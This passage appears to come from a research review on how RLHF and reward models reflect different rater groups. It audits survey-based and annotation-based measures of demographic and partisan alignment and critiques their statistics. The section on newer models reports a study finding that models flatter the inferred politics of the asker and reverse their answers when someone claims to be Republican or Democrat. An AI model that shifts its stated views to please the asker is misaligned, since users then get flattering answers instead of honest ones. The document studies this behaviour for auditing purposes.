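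Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that RLHF follows majority preferences under assumptions that often hold in practice, which seems to contradict the example with the colors. One of these assumptions, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), is that a single rater judges each pair. The "majority" on a pair is then one person's choice, so we can learn little from the result about how training settles a conflict between groups.

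The Borda theorem has limits because real reward models cannot score every response independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on which is better. A surprising result on one item may therefore come from the reward model's limited flexibility rather than from which raters' preferences it reflects.

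### Why raters disagree in practice

The examples so far assume that disagreement follows group lines. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what raters disagree about, using individual votes from two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The paper counts a pair as diverging if raters chose different responses, leaving out pairs on which they had only slight preferences or saw a tie. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

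They then read samples of these pairs and classified the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38 percent in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. Formatting was a cause in 20 and 32 percent of pairs, respectively, and errors in the responses in 14 and 24 percent. In another 20 and 22 percent, the task was vague and the two responses reflected different interpretations of it. In MultiPref, 20 percent involved two different ways of refusing a request.

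Raters can disagree often even when their groups don't differ, which limits what group labels can explain. Suppose 70 percent of every age band, party and country prefers the shorter of two answers. Four randomly chosen raters then won't all agree about 75 percent of the time. A high rate of disagreement therefore can't show whether some groups prefer longer answers more than others do. To find that out, an auditor has to compare the share of each group that prefers the longer answer.

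Raters sometimes disagree because they were given different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some raters had judged responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a reward model preferred the harmful answer 4 percent of the time when trained on the harmlessness ratings, 52 percent when trained on the helpfulness ratings, and 25 percent when trained on both. If a company gave one set of instructions to raters in one country and the other set to raters in another, an auditor could mistake the difference in instructions for a difference in culture.

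Forcing raters to choose between responses can also exaggerate disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three responses separately. On 79 percent of 107 prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of their three raters. The researchers connect this to Malaysia's diversity of cultural viewpoints, but the figure is weak evidence for that, because participants accepted 65 percent of all responses and random acceptances at that rate would produce about 80 percent. The study does show that a response can lose a vote and still be acceptable to most raters.

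### Reward models that can't tell a split from a consensus

In theory, a reward model trained on every vote should give nearly equal scores to responses that divide raters evenly. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with individual votes. They then measured how strongly each model favored the response it scored higher in pairs not used for training.

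| Average predicted chance that the favorite wins | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Raters diverge | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Raters diverge strongly | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| Most raters see a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

The reward models were less confident about ties, but almost as confident about pairs that divided raters as about pairs they agreed on. Training on all the votes lowered the models' confidence for all kinds of pairs and did little to help distinguish disagreement from agreement. A small reward gap was slightly worse than chance at identifying disagreement. Reward models that predicted a distribution of scores for each response did better, though still far from perfectly.

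The theorem that reward models reproduce vote shares covers only pairs in the training data, so these results don't contradict it. On a new pair, the reward model has to generalize from patterns such as length and tone, which may look the same whether raters agree or not. The results do mean that the 60/40 calculation can understate how one-sided the outputs will be. If a reward model gives A an 80 percent chance on a pair that splits raters 58 to 42, the same penalty weight of 0.1 would leave B with about one output in a million. Auditors with access to the reward model should calculate one baseline from the votes and another from the reward model's scores. A difference between the two would show that the reward model had changed the result before the language model was trained.

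### Other objectives as alternative baselines

A developer might not want to count every rater equally. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, trains the model to maximize the reward of the worst-off group. Here is how several objectives would treat the two groups in the 60/40 example if training started from a neutral model.

| Objective | Share of outputs that are A |
|---|---|
| Maximize the worst-off group's reward | 50% |
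| Match the pooled vote share | 58% |
| Standard objective with pooled votes, w = 0.1 | 96% |
| Standard objective with the groups' own rewards averaged by size, w = 0.1 | 99% |
| Always give the response with more votes | 100% |

The first row is based on the assumption that each group's less preferred response has a reward of zero. This assumption can't be tested with comparisons, because they depend only on the gaps between a group's rewards. Adding ten points to all of one group's rewards would leave its votes unchanged but could change which group counts as worst off. Shirali and colleagues therefore conclude that only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards gives a ranking that can be determined from preference data. Developers can still use a max-min objective, but they have to decide how to put different groups' rewards on the same scale.

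The table also shows why readers can't infer a developer's objective from a single number. A model that gives A half the time might be the result of max-min training, of standard training on equal numbers of raters from each group, or of preference training that left a neutral starting model unchanged.

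## Comparing models with opinion surveys

The baselines in the previous section need the raters' votes, which companies rarely publish. Opinion polls are public, and pollsters record respondents' age, income, religion and party. Many researchers therefore ask a model poll questions and measure how close its answers are to those of each group. This compares the model with members of the public, so even a close match wouldn't show that anyone in the group had rated the model's responses.

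### From a poll question to a score

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset built from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to family life, along with the answers of 60 overlapping groups, such as Democrats, widowed people and Southerners.

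The researchers showed the model each question with the options labeled A, B, C and so on, then recorded the probability it gave each letter as its next word. They left out the option to refuse and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. They then compared this distribution of the model's answers with the distribution in each group.

Their measure of distance is the Wasserstein distance, W, which counts how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. It treats "a lot" as closer to "some" than to "not at all". With N options, W can be at most N − 1, so the score is

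agreement = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

A score of 1 is a perfect match. Here is an invented question about how much people worry about facial-recognition cameras.

| | A lot | Some | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters under 35 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Raters over 55 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Model | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |

Moving 10 percent of the model's answers one step, from "some" to "a lot", would match the younger raters' distribution. W is therefore 0.1, and the score is 1 − 0.1/3, or 0.97. For the older raters, W is the sum of the gaps between running totals. The model gives "a lot" 20 percentage points more often than they do, "a lot" or "some" 40 points more often, and one of the first three options 30 points more often, so W is 0.9 and the score is 0.70.

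### Base models and tuned models

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Some were base models, trained only on internet text, and developers tuned the others with human feedback. The table shows some of the scores for OpenAI's base model davinci and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| Respondents | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
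|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate degree | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 |

The base model was closest to moderates and people with low incomes or little education, while the tuned model was closest to liberals and people with higher incomes and more education. The tuned model also matched every group less closely than the base model did, which Santurkar and colleagues take as a sign that human feedback had made models less representative.

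Part of that drop occurs because a model that answers confidently scores poorly against a divided group. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option. If a group splits 55–45 on a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.55, while a model that answers at random scores 0.95. The sharpening that preference training tends to produce can therefore lower the score even when the model always gives the majority's answer. Santurkar and colleagues also compared text-davinci-003 with each group's most popular answers on contentious topics and found it close to those of liberals and moderates.

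The table also doesn't show one model before and after tuning. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on text-davinci-002, which came from a different base model, code-davinci-002. Text-davinci-002 already leaned toward people with postgraduate degrees (0.766, against 0.750 for those who hadn't finished high school), although OpenAI had trained it by supervised fine-tuning on examples that people wrote. AI21's j1-grande and its tuned version are a better pair, though Santurkar and colleagues warn that AI21 might have tuned the first one too. Both leaned toward the less educated group (0.812 against 0.789 in the tuned version).

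Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the workers described in an earlier OpenAI paper, many of whom were young and had college degrees. But they say they can't conclude that the method recovers who the raters were, because the data and workers behind OpenAI's products aren't public. The age results support that caution. The gap between the youngest and oldest respondents fell from 0.025 for davinci to 0.002 for text-davinci-003, although one might expect tuning to widen it because OpenAI's earlier paper reported almost no workers over 65.

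### The 500 contentious questions

Santurkar and colleagues separately tested whether a model can imitate a group on request, using 500 questions on which 22 selected groups "frequently disagree". This set resembles a divergence subset, but they give no minimum gap like Gilens's ten points and don't select for any particular pair of groups. A question could be included because atheists and Protestants disagree about it, even if Democrats and Republicans don't.

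The looser rule suits testing how well a model imitates many groups. It is less suited to testing whether a model sides with Democrats or Republicans, because an unknown number of the questions don't divide the two parties. An auditor running the second test should select questions again from the full set, keeping those with at least a stated gap between the two parties, and also report the results for all 1,498.

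### Reward models that lean the other way

Elle applied the same score to seven public reward models and found almost the opposite pattern. On OpinionQA, the models best matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. The models tended to rank the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Agreement was strongest for income groups (0.91) and parties (0.83) and much weaker for education (0.42), ethnicity (0.30) and citizenship (0.05). The finding about education is therefore less consistent across models than the overall average suggests.

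Elle also used PRISM, the international dataset of rated chatbot conversations. Elle's version has 27,172 exchanges and divides the raters into 60 groups by nine attributes, including age, education, religion and region but not political party. Competing responses have no natural order, so Elle replaced W with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores order. The models' agreement with all raters combined ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia 7B.

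That range is hard to interpret, since a reward model's score can change just because its rewards are more spread out. Groups are even harder to compare on PRISM because its raters wrote their own prompts, so a group's score depends on what its members asked about as well as on which responses they preferred. The order of the groups was also less consistent across models on PRISM, with rank correlations between 0.08 and 0.66 for individual attributes.

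One explanation for the opposite tilts is that the score favors groups whose answers are evenly divided. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. After averaging, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. If a model answers yes half the time, a group that splits 55–45 scores 0.95 and one that splits 80–20 scores 0.70, although the model hasn't followed either group.

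Census questions ask for facts such as the respondent's sex, so it isn't surprising that a model has no consistent answer. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same connection on the Pew questions between how evenly a group's answers were spread and how well they agreed with the models' answers. Low-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics gave the most evenly spread answers within their demographic categories, and Santurkar and colleagues had found these groups closest to the base models. People over 65 and widowed people gave the least evenly spread answers and matched the base models poorly.

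This could also explain Elle's results. The groups the reward models matched best included Southerners, people with incomes under $30,000 and people who chose "other" as their party, and davinci also scored highest with these groups within region, income and party. If a reward model gives similar scores to all the options, its distribution will be nearly flat, and the groups whose answers are most evenly split will look closest to it. Several such reward models would also rank the groups in much the same order, even if they had learned nothing about any group. Comparing each group with an imaginary respondent who chooses at random would show how much of the tilt toward certain groups arises this way.

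A language model can match one group best even when the reward model that trained it matches another group best. Suppose a reward model gives "yes" a 55 percent chance, while 80 percent of graduates and 52 percent of people without a degree say yes. The reward model scores 0.75 with the graduates and 0.97 with the others. With a neutral starting model and a penalty weight of 0.1, the formula from the previous section gives a language model that says yes 88 percent of the time. That model scores 0.92 with the graduates and 0.64 with the others. The order reverses because training strengthens the reward model's slight preference for "yes".

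No study has yet traced the two tilts to this cause. Elle's reward models weren't the ones OpenAI used, and reward models can inherit different values from their base models' training text. A fair test would score a reward model and the language model trained with it on the same questions.

### Changing the options changes the answers

Option order strongly affects some models' answers. All 43 models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested had a substantial bias related to the letter A, and neither preference training nor other tuning noticeably weakened it. Even after they averaged over different orders, GPT-4's answers were closer to the census results than to a uniform distribution on only six of the 25 questions.

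Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the answer options in random order. They report that the scores changed slightly but the overall trends didn't. Their appendix supports this for OpenAI's larger tuned models but not for every other model. The table shows each model's score with Democrats minus its score with Republicans.

| Model | Original order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
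| davinci (base) | +0.012 | −0.003 |
| j1-grande | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| j1-grande, tuned version | +0.019 | −0.011 |
| text-davinci-002 | +0.020 | +0.044 |
| text-davinci-003 | +0.039 | +0.047 |

Three of the nine models (davinci, the tuned j1-grande and j1-jumbo) switched from being closer to Democrats to being closer to Republicans when the order was randomized. In AI21's pair, tuning moved the model toward Democrats with the original order but toward Republicans with the random one, so we can't say which way tuning moved it. The lean of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 toward Democrats is much better supported, since it grew when the order changed.

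Santurkar and colleagues defend the method by noting that people are sensitive to option order too. But Pew showed its respondents scales in their natural order, so a model given "not too much, a great deal, a fair amount, not at all" is answering a different question from the one people saw. Changes in wording also tend to affect the overall scores more than they affect the differences between groups. On the 500 contentious questions, adding a general instruction to read carefully and choose one option raised davinci's score with people under 30 from 0.796 to 0.837, while the gap between that score and its score with people over 65 only fell from 0.025 to 0.018. It is therefore reasonable to give the ranking of the groups more weight than the scores themselves, but only if the ranking stays the same across several versions of the question.

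How a researcher collects the answers can matter even more. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked models to imitate particular groups and compared ways of obtaining a distribution of answers. They measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the group's, so lower numbers are better.

| How GPT-4 expressed the group's answers | Distance from the group |
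|---|---|
| Probability of each letter | 0.550 |
| A list of 30 simulated answers | 0.278 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| For comparison, an equal share for every option | 0.363 |

GPT-4 did much worse than an even spread by the first method and much better by the last. Meister and colleagues conclude that letter probabilities underestimate how well models can represent a group. They also found these probabilities badly wrong when they told a model a coin's exact bias and asked it to simulate a flip.

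To audit whom a model follows, however, an auditor should ask the model for its own answer many times and count the results. The percentages it states for Democrats measure what it can report about them, and it could report their views perfectly while giving every user a Republican answer.

### High agreement without responsiveness

Even a stable score measures only agreement. Suppose three equally large groups answer two yes-or-no questions, most people overall prefer yes on both, and a model always gives the majority's answer.

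| | Left | Moderate | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say yes to the first question | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Say yes to the second question | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Model's average score | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

On average, the model is closest to the moderates, although it is closer to the left on the first question and to the right on the second. A report that this model "reflects moderate views" would be accurate about the average but would suggest that moderates influenced the model, which they may not have. If the developer had removed every moderate from the pool and kept equal numbers from the left and right, "yes" would still have won both votes by 60 percent to 40.

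A model can score well even if its answers hardly depend on the question. OpenAI's ada, with 350 million parameters, was the smallest base model in the study by Santurkar and colleagues, yet it scored 0.822 for similarity to moderates' opinions, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.705. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models this small have an especially strong bias toward the answer labelled A, so ada's score is weak evidence that it had picked up moderate opinions.

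A researcher could estimate responsiveness from survey data, but would first have to score the answers along a common direction, such as support for more regulation, and drop the many questions that can't be scored this way. The published agreement scores were computed without this step.

### A survey of newer models

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models in April 2026: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Developers have since released more capable models, but these six are much closer to current chatbots than the models in the studies above.

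Each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57 to 63 percent of 1,540 Pew questions. The range rose to 75 to 82 percent on the 293 questions where the parties differed by more than 0.2 on the study's measure. These 293 questions are a proper divergence subset, with a named pair of groups and a stated cutoff. The lean looked smaller on the full set because most of its questions divided the parties less.

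Fifty percent may not be the right benchmark for these figures, because a model that always chose the first option might also be closer to one party on well over half of the questions. The comparison also uses opinions from 2017 to 2021, and the parties' views may have changed since.

Törnberg and Schimmel then took the 500 questions with the largest party gaps and added a sentence about who was asking.

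| Sentence before the question | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question." | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." | 14–43% |

All six models were closer to Republicans on most questions when the asker claimed to be a Republican. Saying the asker was a university researcher changed the results by no more than five points for any model. Repeating the main test several times gave similar results, so random variation in the answers doesn't explain the reversal.

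Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a model given a bare poll question assumes the asker is an academic who wants a left-leaning answer. On the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the prompt didn't describe the asker, the models named the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time and the Republican answer 11 percent. This supports their explanation, but a model might also name the Democratic answer because it would have given that answer itself.

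Törnberg and Schimmel's second argument is that the models that started furthest left also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). This is weak evidence, since it comes from only six models. The correlation would also tend to appear if every model ended up in roughly the same place when talking to a Republican, because those that started further left would have further to go. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean under the usual prompt is real, and they don't claim that a neutral prompt would remove it.

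The reversal makes it hard to tell which raters a model follows. Suppose Democratic and Republican raters each rewarded responses that agreed with them, and the model learned to recognize who was asking. It could then follow each group's preferences when talking to members of that group. A survey with no information about the asker would reveal only which kind of asker the model treats as the default, so an auditor should repeat the survey with several descriptions of the asker and report all the results.

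### When people of both parties judge the answers

Asking a model to choose a letter is also very different from how people normally use a chatbot. The political scientist Andrew Hall makes this criticism of political quizzes in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer instead asked Americans to judge the political slant of models' written answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments by 10,007 people, covering 24 models and 30 political topics.

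Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the slant that people saw, particularly among Republicans. The perceived slant is good evidence that the lean in multiple-choice surveys isn't caused only by answer letters and option order, because readers also saw it in ordinary prose, even readers who might be expected to welcome it.

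Measured slant still depends on who is judging. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes new ratings of models released by late summer 2025. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in each of the five major models, and Democrats saw left-wing slant in only three. The average rating would therefore change if the sample contained more Republicans, even if the models' answers stayed the same. Replacing the human raters with an AI model doesn't solve this, since Hall reports that AI judgments of slant often differ from people's.

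The raters also scored the answers' quality, which is closer to what annotators do in preference training. Republicans gave Republican-slanted answers higher scores than Democrats did, and the reverse was true of Democratic-slanted answers. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest scores to answers without a slant. Some of this may be circular, because people who dislike an answer may be quicker to call it slanted.

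If the pattern is real, a person's opinion on a policy predicts poorly which response they would choose. A Democrat who wants stricter gun laws may still prefer a chatbot that presents both sides, and so may a Republican who opposes them. Training on either person's ratings would push the model toward neutrality. A model that answers surveys like a Democrat could therefore have acquired that lean even if no rater preferred it.

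## Comparing models with individual ratings, item by item

Several research teams have asked people and language models to rate the same comments, emails or conversations. These ratings show how people judge particular texts, which surveys of their opinions on issues don't. Because the teams know each rater's race, gender or age, they can calculate each group's average rating of every item and compare it with the model's. Of all the ways to study models, this is the closest to Gilens's design, with items in place of policy proposals, a group's average rating in place of its support, and the model's rating in place of the outcome. The raters in these studies didn't train the models, so the results show how closely a model agrees with each group, not how much the group influenced it.

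The most common measure is the correlation, r, between the model's ratings and the group's averages. It is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Constant differences in strictness don't affect it, so if one group rates every conversation ten points more harmful than another does, the model's correlation with both groups will be the same.

### Ten groups and 350 conversations

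*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues) describes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. American raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation for problems such as harm, unfair bias and misinformation. Every rater judged every conversation, whereas most annotation projects get three to five ratings per item. The researchers recruited 123 raters and later dropped 19 for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label.

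In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) used a version of these data with 112 raters, divided by race and gender into ten groups of about 11 people. They prompted GPT-4 to analyze each conversation and then classify it as safe or not. GPT-4's labels had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of raters who called a conversation unsafe. The median rater's correlation with that share was 0.51, so GPT-4's labels correlated more strongly with average opinion than most raters' did.

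Movva and colleagues calculated GPT-4's correlation with each group's average ratings to find out whether it agreed more with some groups. They then shuffled the race and gender labels among the raters 5,000 times to see what correlations random groups of the same sizes would produce. Each of the ten groups' real correlations fell within the range that covered 99 percent of its shuffled ones. But these ranges were wide, running from 0.44 to 0.64 for Latina women, so the results are consistent with GPT-4 agreeing equally with all ten groups or moderately better with some of them.

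The groups did judge safety differently. Earlier work on the same data found, for example, that white men were more likely to call conversations safe. Such a difference doesn't affect a correlation if it is the same on every item. Like the other comparisons in this section, the correlation also combines contested conversations with those on which everyone agreed.

GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most raters called unsafe. In 17 of these, the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal question. GPT-4 was stricter than most raters on another 21 conversations, usually because the chatbot had made a biased statement or failed to condemn a hateful one. These patterns look more like the effect of a different set of rules than of one rater group's views, although GPT-4's prompt may have contributed to them.

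### The noise ceiling

Suppose 60 percent of a group prefers one response to another, and five randomly chosen members compare the two. The chance that at least three of the five prefer the more popular response is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

A model that always gave the group's true majority choice would therefore match the measured majority only about 68 percent of the time. This rate is the noise ceiling, the highest agreement such a model could reach. It comes from the same kind of random error that affected Gilens's surveys, and it depends on how many people rate each item and how divided the group is.

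| Raters per item | Ceiling if the group splits 60–40 | Ceiling if the group splits 80–20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% |
| 5 | 68% | 94% |
| 11 | 75% | 99% |
| 25 | 85% | over 99% |

Unequal numbers of raters can make a model look biased when it isn't. For example, two groups may have identical views, each splitting 60–40 in favor of the same response on every item, and a model may always give that response. If 25 members of one group and five of the other rate each item, the model will match the first group's majority vote about 85 percent of the time and the second group's about 68 percent.

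Keeping only the contested items makes this worse. The measured majorities of the two groups would differ on 37 percent of the items by chance alone, and on those items the model would match the majority of the 25-rater group 72 percent of the time. An auditor could easily report that the model favors that group, even though the two groups agree about everything.

Correlations have a ceiling too. If c is the correlation between two individual raters' scores and n is the number of raters in the group, the highest correlation a model can be expected to reach with the group's average is

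√(n × c / (1 + (n − 1) × c))

Movva and colleagues split their raters randomly into two halves and found a correlation of 0.95 between the halves' averages, which implies that c is about 0.25. The formula predicts a correlation with the group's true average of 0.50 for one rater and 0.71 for the average of three raters. They measured 0.51 and 0.72. For a group of 11 the ceiling is 0.89, well above GPT-4's 0.59, so noise in the ratings isn't the main reason GPT-4 fell short.

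### Five datasets and one consistent difference

In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash to rate texts from five datasets of offensive language and hate speech. The datasets contain 219,359 ratings by people whose gender and ethnicity are known.

Most differences between groups changed from one dataset to another. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with women's ratings than with men's in four datasets and less strongly in the fifth. The models matched Hispanic raters better than they matched White raters in one dataset and worse in two others. Both models' ratings correlated less strongly with Asian raters' than with White raters' in all four datasets that include Asian raters, but in one of them the difference could easily have been due to chance. Only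 the difference between White and Black raters was statistically clear in all five datasets, and in each one both models correlated more strongly with the White raters' averages. When Alipour and colleagues used each group's majority label instead of its average, this difference became uncertain for Gemini in two datasets.

White raters also supplied far more ratings than Black raters in every dataset, between 62 and 83 percent of the total. The Black raters' averages were therefore noisier, which would produce a difference in this direction even if the two groups held the same views. The confidence intervals that Alipour and colleagues report don't correct for this, because they allow for random variation in the size of the difference, whereas noise in a group's averages lowers the correlation every time.

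We can estimate the size of the problem in one of the five, POPQUORN, which includes ratings of how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments are. The published figures imply about 6.4 White raters per comment. Only 1,003 comments had any Black raters, with an average of about 1.6 on those comments, and only 708 had any Asian raters, with an average of about 1.3. Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) report in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* how much each group's average rating varies from comment to comment. Averages of fewer ratings vary more, and the size of this increase implies that c is about 0.18 in these data.

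| Group | Raters per comment | Estimated ceiling | GPT-4o mini's correlation | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6.4 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 87% |
| Black | 1.6 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 82% |
| Asian | 1.3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | about 100% |

Most of the gap between GPT-4o mini's correlation with White raters (0.67) and its correlation with Black raters (0.42) reflects how many people in each group rated each comment. The model reached 87 percent of the ceiling for White raters, and reaching the same percentage for Black raters would have given a correlation of only 0.44. This calculation is rough because it assumes that individual raters are equally noisy in every group, and the small remaining difference may or may not be real.

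Alipour and colleagues also ran a logistic regression on individual ratings, which avoids this problem because each observation is one person's score. The outcome was whether the model gave exactly the same label as the rater. Pseudo-R² measures how much the predictors improve the regression's fit, with 0 meaning no improvement. With only the dataset, gender and ethnicity as predictors, it was 0.015. It rose to 0.213 when they added how much raters disagreed about the text, how offensive the rater found it compared with other raters, how close the rater was to the average of their own gender and ethnic group, and the label the rater gave.

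Alipour and colleagues call most of these additions confounders and conclude that they matter more than demographics. But some of the improvement is automatic. When raters split evenly between two labels, a model can't match more than half of them, so disagreement among raters will always predict disagreement with the model. The additions also didn't remove the difference between Black and White raters. Starting from a match rate of 60 percent, the coefficients correspond to a rate 1.7 points lower for Black raters before the additions and 2.9 points lower after them. For Asian raters, the rate is 4.3 points lower before and 3.1 points lower after.

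Group differences can matter even when pseudo-R² is low. Suppose 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of an equally large group prefer a response. Group membership explains only 1 percent of the variation in individual votes, but the two groups' majorities disagree. A model could match the first group's majority on every such item, and this would barely show up in a regression on individual ratings.

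### Different conclusions from the same ratings

Sun and colleagues compared nine models with POPQUORN's ratings of offensive comments and of the politeness of 3,718 emails. They found most of the models closer to White raters than to Black or Asian raters on both tasks, and several closer to women than to men on politeness. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) used the same ratings to test GPT-4o and Claude. They found a gap between White and Black raters, but no significant difference between White and Asian raters or between men and women.

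One reason for the conflict is that Sun and colleagues measured the distance between a model's score and each group's average. An average of one or two ratings will usually be further from a model's score than an average of six, even if the groups agree completely. With POPQUORN's numbers of raters, a model whose errors were typically about one point on the five-point scale would appear roughly 0.24 points further from Black raters than from White raters for this reason alone. Sun and colleagues found a gap of 0.22 for GPT-4 on offensiveness. The false gap can disappear when a model gives the lowest score, because no rating can be below it, so the effect will vary between models.

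Schäfer and colleagues instead compared the models with individual ratings, using three randomly chosen raters per item. A single rating is about equally noisy whichever group it comes from, unless one group is more divided than another. The models were still further from Black raters than from White raters, by 0.19 to 0.22 points on offensiveness and 0.14 to 0.15 on politeness. This is better evidence of a real difference, though the difference is small on a five-point scale. It could arise because Black raters scored more strictly. They gave comments an average offensiveness score of 2.10, compared with 1.87 from White raters, so a model that usually scored below both groups would be further from Black raters even if both groups ranked the comments in the same order.

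The two studies' findings on gender differ less than they seem to. On politeness, Sun and colleagues found GPT-4's ratings 0.065 points closer to women's than to men's, and Schäfer and colleagues found GPT-4o's and Claude's 0.05 points closer. Only the first result was statistically significant. Schäfer and colleagues accounted for each person rating many items and possibly being unusually strict or lenient. Sun and colleagues' regression did not, so it probably overstates how certain the difference is.

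Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, concluded that models do not generally favor any group. They tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash on both POPQUORN tasks and on two datasets of toxic comments. The three models tended to favor the same groups within a dataset, but the favored groups differed between datasets. For example, the models agreed more with white raters on POPQUORN but more with non-white raters on NLPositionality, a dataset of social media posts. Disagreement among the raters was by far the strongest predictor of disagreement with the model.

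This seems to contradict Alipour and colleagues, who found much lower correlations with Black raters than with White raters on NLPositionality. But the two teams mostly studied different raters. Brown and colleagues counted 766 non-white and 296 white raters, while Alipour and colleagues' version of the dataset has only 412 raters, and most of its ratings came from White people. A single non-white category can also hide low agreement with Black raters if agreement with the other non-white raters is higher.

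Both teams found small differences between groups, but one described them as a consistent bias and the other as no substantial concern. Brown and colleagues report probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55 for agreement with one group over another, where 0.50 means no difference. Before Alipour and colleagues added the other predictors, their regression coefficient for Black raters was equivalent to about 0.48 on that scale, which is within Brown and colleagues' range.

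The strongest evidence of a racial difference comes from *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026). They tested 23 open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on the POPQUORN tasks and on ratings of how intimate tweets are. For each item they compared the probabilities the model gave to the five possible ratings with the distribution of each group's ratings, using the same score as Santurkar and colleagues' survey study. All the base models and at least most of the instruction-tuned ones were closer to White raters than to Black or Asian raters, and the models were generally closest to raters with college degrees. When Occhipinti and colleagues equalized the number of raters in each group, the racial gaps shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for the instruction-tuned models and most of the base models.

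The average gap between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. The base models' gap may include more of the false gap, so instruction tuning didn't necessarily halve the bias. Base models' predictions are nearly flat, and, as in the surveys, flat predictions favor groups with spread-out ratings. Here, those tend to be the groups with more raters per item. The age results are a better hint that later training changed something, since base models were generally closest to the oldest raters and most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest. But instruction tuning combines example responses with preference training, so this comparison can't show that any rater caused the change.

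None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

### A "robust" misalignment that may not depend on the model

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) report a pattern of demographic misalignment that holds across models and tasks. They tested four small models from the Llama and Qwen families on four datasets of harmful content, looking for "ghost predictions", labels the model gave an item that no human rater had chosen for it. They calculated how unusual each model's ghost predictions were and summarized the results by their three quartiles. They then described each human rater with three similar numbers and checked which raters were most like the model.

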